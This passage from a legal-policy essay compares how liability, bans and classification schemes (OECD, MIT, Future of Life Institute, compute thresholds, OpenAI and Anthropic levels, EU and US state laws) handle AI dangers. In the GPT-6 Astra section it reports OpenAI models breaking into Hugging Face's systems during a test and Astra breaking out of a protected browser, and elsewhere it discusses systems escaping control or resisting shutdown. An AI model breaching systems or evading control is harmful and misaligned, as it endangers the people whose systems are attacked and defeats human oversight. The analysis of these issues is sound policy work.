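An Illinois patient who is hurt because a developer ignored its safety framework will therefore get nothing from SB 315 itself and will have to rely on ordinary tort law. Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, thinks this is a general weakness of how governments have chosen to regulate AI. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, she argues that risk regulation doesn't usually compensate injured people. It also lacks the feedback lawsuits provide, since an injury that no regulator foresaw can still end up in court and change what companies do.

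She adds that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to count, and that it tends to assume a technology will go ahead once someone has fixed its faults. A ban avoids that assumption, because it treats not using the technology as an option. But a ban compensates nobody either, so people hurt by an illegal system still need a right to sue.

Europe has the same gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers loss of data and medically recognised psychological harm. Li, who analysed the draft, explains that it would not help someone who lost a job opportunity because a recruitment system had learned from discriminatory data, since learning from such data doesn't make a product "defective". It is also unlikely to help people whom a social media company has manipulated with AI, because they may never notice and courts are unlikely to treat a loss of autonomy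 alone as damage.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under some conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's output. Li doubted that this would help much, because victims would have needed some evidence of their own before they could demand the company's. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Li suggests that if reforming tort law is too difficult, governments should set up other compensation schemes.

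### Which dangers suit liability and which suit a ban

Shavell thought the law had roughly sorted ordinary accidents into liability and major health and environmental hazards into regulation, usually with some of each. The same test gives different answers for different AI systems:

| Danger | Main weakness of liability | Most suitable instrument |
|---|---|---|
| A companion chatbot contributes to a user's death | Proving that the chatbot caused it | Liability, with basic safety rules |
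| A debt chatbot costs each of many users £600 | Few people sue over a small loss | A regulator that can order refunds, or higher damages for those who sue |
| A recruitment system discriminates | Applicants don't find out, and courts may not recognise the loss | Audits, with compensation set by statute |
| A gang uses the flaw-finding model to shut down a hospital | Tracing the attack to the model | Limits on who can buy it, with compulsory insurance |
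| A biology model helps someone start an epidemic | No company can pay for the damage | Rules before release, or a ban |

In the last row, the state can't rely on making the developer pay after the harm occurs, but rules milder than a ban may still be enough. A ban is justified if the model would do more harm than good even with the best available precautions.

Suppose the $10 billion developer could halve its 1-in-1,000 risk by spending $100 million on better security. The remaining risk would still have an expected harm of $500 million, so releasing the model with this security would have an expected cost to society of $600 million. The regulator should require the security and allow the release if the model's benefits are worth $900 million, but ban the model if they are worth $400 million. Under liability alone, the developer would not buy the security in either case, because it would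 save only $5 million in expected damages. It would release the model without the security if it expected to earn more than $10 million from it.

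## Schemes for classifying AI hazards

The regulator in that last example knew one developer's risk, costs and benefits. A legislature can't work out such figures for every model someone might build, so it has to ban a class of systems and describe the class clearly enough for developers to tell whether their systems are in it. Clarity matters most when the penalty is prison. But every class will include some harmless systems and leave out some dangerous ones, and which ones depends on the criteria the law uses to classify them.

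A law can classify AI systems by hazard, meaning what a system is able to do, or by risk, which also depends on who uses the system, where, and how many people are exposed. It can also classify them by harm, based on either what a system has already done or which human interest it damages. The EU's risk tiers are based mostly on use, while some proposals to prohibit superintelligence list "precursor skills", which are hazards.

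If a law classifies AI models by hazard, a model that finds software flaws is in the same class whether it runs on a guarded machine or a public website. If the law classifies by risk, the model moves to a lower class when 900 of the 1,000 hospitals with the flawed software install the repair. If the law classifies by past harm, the model isn't in any class until a gang uses it to attack someone.

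### Hazard and exposure in chemicals law

European chemicals law bases some restrictions on hazard and others on risk. Under a 2009 regulation on pesticides, the EU normally refuses to approve an ingredient that it classifies as a known or presumed cause of cancer in humans, however little of it farmers would spray. It allows narrow exceptions, such as when people's exposure would be negligible. The EU's restrictions on dichloromethane, a solvent in paint strippers, depend on the risk in each setting. Its fumes can kill someone working in a closed room, so shops may not sell strippers that contain it to the public, but factories with proper ventilation may still use them.

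The pesticide rule is quick to apply because officials only have to find out what the substance does. However, it bans useful products even where nobody would receive a dangerous dose. A country that applied the same rule to drinks would have to ban wine, since alcohol causes cancer. The rule for dichloromethane allows the useful applications, but it requires officials to predict how people will behave, and those predictions will be wrong when someone takes a tin home from the factory.

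Hazard rules and risk rules have similar drawbacks for AI. A hazard rule would ban the flaw-finding model even after the hospitals' repair had removed most of the risk. A risk rule would take account of the repair, but the regulator would have to find out which hospitals had installed it. Exposure can also change faster for software than for a solvent, because one leak can make the model available to everyone overnight.

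Emergency planners often sort risks with a matrix of frequency and consequence. York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards* describes one that counts a hazard as high risk if either its frequency or its consequence is high. The debt chatbot would be high risk because it hurts people often, and the biology model because an epidemic would be severe. Putting them in the same class doesn't help much, since the chatbot calls for refunds and the biology model calls for rules before release.

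### The OECD's hazards and MIT's list of risks

In the OECD's scheme, Perset and Aranda define an AI hazard as an event or circumstance in which developing or using an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A hazard is serious if it could plausibly lead to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a disaster too large for a society to handle with its own resources. Perset and Aranda add that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, not simply AI models in general. Chemists use "hazard" more narrowly, for the harm a substance can do regardless of where it is.

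Selling the flaw-finding model openly while hospitals still run the flawed program is a serious hazard by this definition. It becomes an incident if an attack delays operations, and a serious incident if a patient dies.

Being in any of these classes creates no duty. The OECD uses the definitions to collect information. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an event, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. The word "plausibly" suits collecting information because reporting something that turns out to be harmless does little harm. It would be a poor trigger for a ban because it sets no minimum probability, and each country decides for itself what counts as serious.

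Researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built a much longer list, the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that other people have described. It held about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks when it opened in August 2024, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

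The repository sorts these risks in two ways. Its causal taxonomy asks whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven subject areas, from discrimination to system failures, with 24 subdomains. The flaw-finding model fits at least three subdomains:

- **AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks**, if a thief gets into the developer's computers and steals it.
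- **Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm**, if a gang uses it against a hospital.
- **AI possessing dangerous capabilities**, simply because of what it can do.

The causal labels change too. The gang's attack is labelled human, intentional and after deployment. If the model breaks into a hospital by itself during training, the labels are AI, presumably unintentional, and before deployment.

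This makes the repository useful for checking whether a draft law omits a risk. Researchers have used its categories to map more than 1,000 AI governance documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). But legislators can't determine from it what to ban, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against treating its data as legal advice. Its percentages measure how often people write about a risk. An earlier edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), analysed 1,612 risks and put 4% under dangerous capabilities and 9% under systems that don't work reliably. Those figures don't mean that an unreliable system is twice as dangerous as one that can design weapons.

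The same edition placed 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before it. A ban on training a model also prevents whatever the model would have done after release, so these figures don't favour either capability bans or deployment bans.

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, proposes classifying AI systems by how many of three traits they have to a high degree. The scheme attaches duties to these classes. A system is autonomous if it can carry out long or complex tasks without much human oversight. It is general if it can do many kinds of task, including ones it wasn't trained for. It is intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best.

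| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the traits | None | None |
| 1 | One trait | None | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two traits | Registration | Approval of a study showing that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| 3 | All three traits | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that people can control it |
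| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until governments agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until governments agree to lift the limit |

The institute puts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in Tier 1 because it is expert but neither general nor autonomous. OpenAI's o3 is in Tier 2 because it is both general and expert.

Tier 3 is formally a licence, but for now it would work much like a ban, because nobody knows how to prove mathematically that a large neural network will never resist being turned off. The institute hopes that AI systems will soon write software that can be proved safe, which developers could release instead.

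The case for counting traits is that a system with all three could replace people or escape their control. That is a good reason to worry about general-purpose agents, but it has little bearing on misuse. A narrow model expert at designing viruses would be in Tier 1 with AlphaFold, and so would the flaw-finding model if it only reads code and writes out instructions. An audit might well reveal how dangerous these models are, but Tier 1 doesn't require the developer to keep the risk below any limit.

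The Future of Life Institute's earlier scheme, published in 2023, would probably have treated the flaw-finding model more strictly. Its third level covered systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, and developers at that level would have needed approval of their safety plans before training. The institute may therefore have moved the model from a class that needs approval to one that needs only an audit.

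### Training-compute thresholds

Tier 4 ignores the three traits and depends on computing power, either in training or in use. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁶, which would have taken it over the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order attached a duty to report to the government, not a ban, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

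The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate the training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. A regulator can also roughly check the figure from the number of chips and how long they ran.

*Before we can regulate AI, we need to know its boundaries* (2024), a guest column in the Illinois newspaper Shaw Local, objects that such thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and will quickly become obsolete. Any numerical limit looks arbitrary, including the alcohol limit for drivers. Obsolescence is a bigger problem. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth of that in three years, and a developer could then build the same dangerous model without reaching the threshold. If the legislature keeps lowering the threshold, the law will cover more and more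 ordinary models.

A threshold can be good enough for deciding which developers to inspect but too crude for deciding which to punish. In a hypothetical example, developers train 1,000 models in a year, and 20 of them could shut down a hospital's network. Fifty models exceed the threshold, including 15 of the dangerous ones. The threshold would work fairly well as a trigger for testing, because it would find three-quarters of the dangerous models and require 35 unnecessary tests. A ban on models above the threshold would stop 35 harmless models and miss five dangerous ones. It would also fail Husak's majority test, since only 30% of the developers punished would have built anything dangerous.

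### High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2

AI developers classify their own models by testing what they can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

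Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones.

| Level | What places a model there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cyber | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems; or it carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Development halts until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards, which then apply during development too |
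| OpenAI High, biological | It gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | As for High, cyber |
| OpenAI Critical, biological | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work itself when connected to equipment | As for Critical, cyber |
| Anthropic CB-1 | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, and security against theft |
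| Anthropic CB-2 | It significantly helps expert teams to make new weapons that could be worse than any past catastrophe | Stronger protection than for CB-1 |

OpenAI judges how much biological help a model gives novices by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. A new model therefore can't escape the High class merely by being no worse than last year's, so small increases in risk across successive models still count. But a separate clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The model would stay in the same class but have weaker safeguards.

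*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be in its safeguards. An internal OpenAI group also recommends the classification, and the company's leaders decide. This self-assessment may be tolerable for a voluntary policy, but a legislature that tied a ban to the Critical level would need someone outside the company to do the testing.

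OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to get results from it. A developer can therefore prove that a model belongs in a dangerous class more easily than that it doesn't.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a model that met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity less than a year and a half after the same critic said the threshold sounded "extremely high".

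On 7 August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had Critical capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical classification. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

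The classification didn't lead to a ban. After other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Under the framework, development at the Critical level should halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decides when it has done so. It was also rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

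OpenAI then restricted Astra's release. Most users would get a version that refuses dangerous requests. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and other approved defenders would get access later. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might stop some of the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

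OpenAI's next Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, is even closer to the flaw-finding model. The model, released on 5 November, is built to find security flaws and show how an attacker could exploit them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Only vetted customers can use it, which is much the same policy as selling the flaw-finding model only to identified hospitals and security firms. That policy did better than a ban in the first set of invented figures. Whether restricting access would do better than a ban here depends on how well OpenAI vets its customers.

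### Organising duties around protected interests

Many harms fall outside these capability classes. For example, a recruitment system that discriminates won't kill thousands of people, and testing for cyberattacks won't reveal how it treats job applicants. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, argues that this kind of classification determines which harms get a regulator. In June 2026 Google proposed a new body to oversee the most advanced models, while leaving chatbots and automated decisions mostly to existing law. Gondwe points out that some of the harms left to existing law develop gradually, with no single violation to complain about.

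In October 2026 a legal scholar proposed starting from the people affected instead. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* sets out four interests that AI can threaten, though the list isn't meant to be complete:

- **Privacy**, when a system improperly collects, uses or discloses personal information.
- **Autonomy**, when it exploits someone's vulnerabilities, manipulates her choices or makes her unhealthily dependent.
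- **Equality**, when it discriminates or reinforces bias.
- **Safety**, when it causes physical or psychological injury or a breach of security.

The scheme covers a system because of the interest it threatens, whatever technology it uses. The law would then set duties for the organisations involved and rights for the people affected. A companion chatbot that made users dependent on it would raise both autonomy and safety issues, which separate laws on privacy and product defects might miss.

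Lu, in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, uses the same four categories and adds two things that make harms worse: nobody is accountable for them, and nobody can see how the system works. Both can let small harms build up across millions of people before anyone corrects them. One of her examples is an algorithm hospitals used to identify patients' needs, which denied treatment to Black people in poor health.

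Some critics of risk regulation offer support for this approach. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski argues that harms to autonomy, dignity and equality don't naturally fit a system built around risk. If a court uses a biased system to decide who gets bail, it is odd to ask only how often the system goes wrong and how much harm each mistake does.

But the four interests don't rank hazards by severity. A chatbot that causes one user distress and a biology model that could cause an epidemic both threaten safety, so a legislature would still need a measure of severity to ban only the second. The scheme may also miss harms that don't fall on anyone in particular. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes harm to individuals, to groups and to society, and argues that remedies for the first two don't always work for the third. For example, widespread fake news might damage an election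 even if no voter could show that it had harmed her.

### The same model in different classes

Suppose the flaw-finding model took 10²⁴ operations to train, and that it reads code and writes instructions but doesn't act by itself. The schemes classify it as follows:

| Scheme | On a guarded machine | On sale to anyone | After a gang uses it to shut down a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Serious hazard, if theft and an attack are plausible | Serious hazard | Incident, or serious incident if a patient dies |
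| MIT repository | Dangerous capabilities | Dangerous capabilities; cyberattacks | The same risks, with a reported incident |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Tier 1, no duties yet | Tier 1, safety audits | Tier 1, safety audits |
| Compute threshold of 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI | At least High, with security controls | At least High, with safeguards against misuse | At least High, with safeguards against misuse |
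| Protected interests | Safety threatened, if theft is possible | Safety and privacy threatened | Safety damaged, and privacy too if the gang read the records |

The sharpest conflict is between the compute threshold and OpenAI's levels. The model needs only a hundredth of the compute in the threshold, so the threshold does not cover it, but it automates exactly what OpenAI's High level describes, so OpenAI's levels require safeguards before anyone has been hurt. The Future of Life Institute's tiers fall in between, because the institute designed them mainly for systems that might escape control. If the developer let the model carry out attacks by itself, the model would move to Tier 2, even though a gang with a competent programmer might do no more damage with it than before.

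Only the OECD's scheme changes the class after an attack, even though the model itself has not changed. That is sensible for recording what happened but useless for a ban meant to prevent the attack. Installing the repair at 900 hospitals wouldn't lower the model's level in OpenAI's or the Future of Life Institute's scheme, since neither sorts by how many people are exposed.

A legislature could reduce these conflicts by using different measures at different stages. It could require developers to submit a model for testing if it exceeds a compute threshold or is built for cyberattacks or biology. Once the tests had shown what the model can do, the regulator could consider who would be exposed before choosing between open sale, sale to vetted customers and a ban. The flaw-finding model would be tested despite its small size, and a large model that could only write poetry would face no further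 requirements after one test.

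## What existing AI laws require to be shown before a ban applies

A legislature that wants to ban a class of AI systems must define the class and say what an authority has to prove before stopping a system in it. The EU, Canada and three American states have drafted rules on what must be proved. Some require evidence that harm is likely, and others require no evidence of harm. The two strictest American bans never took effect.

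### The eight bans in Article 5

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains its outright bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks one faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the courts can settle what the Act means, but they show how the Commission expects national authorities to read it.

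| Practice | What an authority has to show | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, and significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely | None |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Use of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, and significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely | None |
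| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personality that leads to detrimental treatment, either in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour | None |
| Predicting crime | An assessment of someone's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to a crime |
| Face scraping | Untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database | None |
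| Inferring emotions | Use of the system on people at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Sorting people by physical data to infer race, beliefs, union membership or sexual orientation | Labelling lawfully acquired data; some police work |
| Live biometric identification | Police use in a public place | Searches for certain victims and suspects; prevention of serious threats |

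(An amending law adds nudification and child abuse image tools to the list from December 2026.)

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability come closest to the likely-harm reading. An authority can act before anyone is harmed, since the Act covers a system that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. It also doesn't have to prove that the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour, only that the system has that effect. Under the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be undone.

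However, harm alone isn't enough for a ban. The debt chatbot's mistakes cost its users money, but no matter how much they lose, Article 5 doesn't apply unless the chatbot also manipulates them or exploits their debts.

It is less clear how likely the harm has to be. Suppose a companion chatbot manipulates its heavy users into giving up their friends, and one in fifty becomes seriously depressed as a result. A 2% chance may not make depression reasonably likely for any particular user, but among a million heavy users, about 20,000 would become depressed. The manipulation ban mentions harm to a "group of persons", which supports adding up the harm across users. The ban on exploiting vulnerability mentions only harm to the person concerned or to another person, so the same argument is harder to make for a chatbot that exploits lonely teenagers.

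For the ban on social scoring, an authority has to show unfavourable treatment rather than harm. A welfare office that scores claimants by what they post about their holidays and then cuts their benefits breaks the rule, even if the claimants can manage without the money. Under the guidelines, the ban also covers systems that are capable of leading to such treatment, or meant to, even if nobody has acted on a score yet.

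The bans on face scraping and on inferring emotions require no proof of harm or bad treatment in the particular case. A face database is illegal even if nobody ever searches it. The people in it are in much the same position as the 6,332 people who could not sue TransUnion for damages in an American federal court because their misleading credit files never left the company. An employer that uses software to infer emotions from its workers' voices breaks the law even if it never disciplines anyone. Under the guidelines, a call centre may use the same software on its customers, so the ban seems to depend on more than the software's danger. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for it: the science behind the software is weak, and employers have power over their workers, who may lose their jobs if they object. The second reason doesn't apply to customers, who can hang up.

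The Act treats live biometric identification by police as wrong unless a danger justifies it, such as a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life. Police have to show that danger, and they normally need approval beforehand from a judge or an independent authority. Most bans start from the opposite presumption, that an activity is allowed unless a risk counts against it.

Enforcement has been slow. Authorities could not impose the fines until 2 August 2025, and many member states missed the deadline for naming those authorities. No fine under Article 5 had become public by early 2026. Older laws cover some of the same conduct. In 2024, before Article 5 applied, the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of scraped faces. The authority relied on the EU's general privacy law, which also doesn't require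 proof that anyone was hurt.

### Ebers's criticism of the EU list

The EU presents Article 5 of the AI Act as the top tier of a system in which the rules become stricter as the risk increases. Ebers (2024) supports such a system in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* but argues that important parts of the Act don't follow it. The Act lists prohibited practices but has no criteria for when a risk becomes unacceptable. When the Commission proposed the Act, it admitted that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament proposed further bans with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the risk categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

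Ebers's other main complaint is that the Act doesn't weigh benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh a particular risk. Under Article 5, a company whose emotion-reading software helped managers notice bullying couldn't make that argument, and would need the software to qualify for the exception for medical or safety reasons. Ebers also points out that the Act doesn't apply to autonomous weapons, or to systems that European companies develop to support dictators abroad, both of which a list that ranked AI systems by danger would almost certainly include.

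CCIA Europe, a technology industry association whose members would benefit from lighter rules, supported Ebers's research. But Ebers takes the point about missing criteria from Lilian Edwards, a law professor who made it in a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body.

The best reply is that some practices violate people's rights whatever their outcome, so the amount of harm they do doesn't explain what is wrong with them. Ebers himself makes much of this argument. He writes that risk regulation adds up effects across a whole society and can therefore dismiss even an immense harm to one person. He adds that it implies rights violations come in measurable degrees, when in his view an activity is either legal or illegal. A worker whose employer secretly monitors her emotions has a complaint even if she is never disciplined and never finds out, because, as in Shooter's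 game of Russian roulette, she may be wronged without being worse off.

But rights still have to be weighed against other interests. European law allows governments to limit most rights, including privacy, if they have a good reason and the limit is proportionate. Article 5, for example, lets police search for a kidnapped child with a tool it otherwise forbids them to use. For scraping and emotion inference, the legislature did the weighing once, for the whole class, so that authorities don't have to repeat it in each case. This makes the bans clear and easy to enforce, but they also prohibit some harmless systems. Ebers is right that "unacceptable risk" is a misleading name for such bans, but he doesn't show that the bans are mistaken.

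### California's test of "unreasonable risk"

American states have focused on frontier models and mass casualties. California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have forbidden a developer to release a very large model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing and complying with the law.

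Under the bill, a critical harm could be any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that commits what would be a serious crime if a person did it, with limited human oversight
- other grave harms of comparable severity

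The bill gave no number for mass casualties.

This was a risk trigger, because the ban could apply before anyone was hurt. American courts usually decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing the likelihood and gravity of the harm with the burden of avoiding it, much as the expected-harm calculation does. With the invented figures for the biology model, the risk is reasonable if the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1 in 1,000,000 and unreasonable if it is 1 in 100,000. A court would have had to choose between those numbers with very little evidence.

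The penalties came closer to requiring harm. A developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations, but only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or was an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that released a model with an unreasonable risk of a distant catastrophe would have broken the law but would not have owed these fines.

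Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models because of their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that small specialised models might be just as dangerous. In other words, his first objection was that the bill responded to a hazard and ignored exposure. That is a fair criticism of how the bill chose which models to cover, but a less fair criticism of the ban, since a court could have considered exposure when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

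A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", which Illinois and New York have since defined in almost the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. SB 53 uses this definition to determine what large developers must write about and report. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

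The definition is narrower than SB 1047's on cyberattacks. SB 1047 covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Under the later definition, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, though help with biological weapons still counts when a human is in charge. If a gang itself carries out the attack on the hospital using the flaw-finding model's instructions, the attack isn't a catastrophic risk, even if 60 patients die. These laws wouldn't cover the flaw-finding model anyway, because they apply only to models above a compute threshold.

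SB 53's definition is wider than SB 1047's in another way. Both leave out harm from information that people could have found elsewhere, which is a test of marginal risk. Under SB 1047, those other sources included smaller AI models that the bill didn't cover. SB 53, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, counts only sources "other than a foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data for many tasks. A developer therefore can't excuse a new model by showing that earlier foundation models gave similar help.

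### What is left of New York's deployment ban

New York came closer than California to a working ban. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm almost as the Illinois liability bill, SB 3444, does, with the same thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

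The state attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation and sought penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Unlike SB 1047's main fines, these penalties did not depend on injury or an imminent threat.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses this ban under the heading of strict liability. That label doesn't fit well, because a developer that had taken every sensible precaution could have argued that the remaining risk was reasonable.

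Another clause could have weakened the ban considerably. It dealt with harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor", such as someone who uses the biology model to start an epidemic. Such harm counted against the developer only if three things were true:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it.
2. The other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
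3. The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm with a different design, better security or better safety protocols.

This is a statutory version of the theory of remote harm, and it would have protected developers from having to answer for everything that strangers do. But a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of an epidemic is foreseeable without being probable. If a court had read "probable" literally, the ban would have covered misuse only when harm was likely, and would have missed the unlikely catastrophes it was written to prevent. The clause would not have protected a developer whose model caused the harm by itself.

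The ban never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to change it, and the amendment became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removes the ban on deployment. The clause about human actors is also gone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York and California now both use a broad standard without the "probable consequence" test. Dropping that test would have made the ban stricter if the ban had remained.

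RAISE still forbids some deployments. Under the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. These conditions don't depend on how dangerous the model is. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and only developers with annual revenues above $500 million must file.

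A developer can also create a ban for itself. It has to follow its own published framework, so if it promises there not to release a biology model until outside experts have tested it, releasing the model early breaks the law. But the Act doesn't require that promise, and the developer can later remove it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty for breaking the framework is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which would do little to deter the developer that refused to buy a $50 million security upgrade.

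Illinois followed the same pattern with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* covers when complying with federal standards can satisfy the bill's requirements. From 2027, the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a filed disclosure statement. The missing statement triggers this ban, whatever the model's risk. The Act's main addition is an annual outside audit, which neither California's law nor New York's amended Act requires. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its own framework, but cannot stop a release.

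In all three laws, even some reporting rules apply only after harm occurs. If a thief copies a frontier model's files, the developer must report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The original RAISE Act covered a theft that showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. *The Frontier Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover any unauthorised access to the files. The case for waiting until someone is hurt is weak here, because a report burdens the developer much less than a ban, and hospitals can use the warning only if it arrives before the attack.

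There is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, because nobody yet knows where unreasonable risk begins. Published tests and incident reports could give a later legislature better numbers than it has now, and a stated aim of New York's amended Act is to build "a robust and transparent evidence environment". But these Acts give the attorney general no power to keep a model off the market, even if the developer's own tests show that it is likely to cause a catastrophe and the attorney general has read a summary of the results.

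### The federal position

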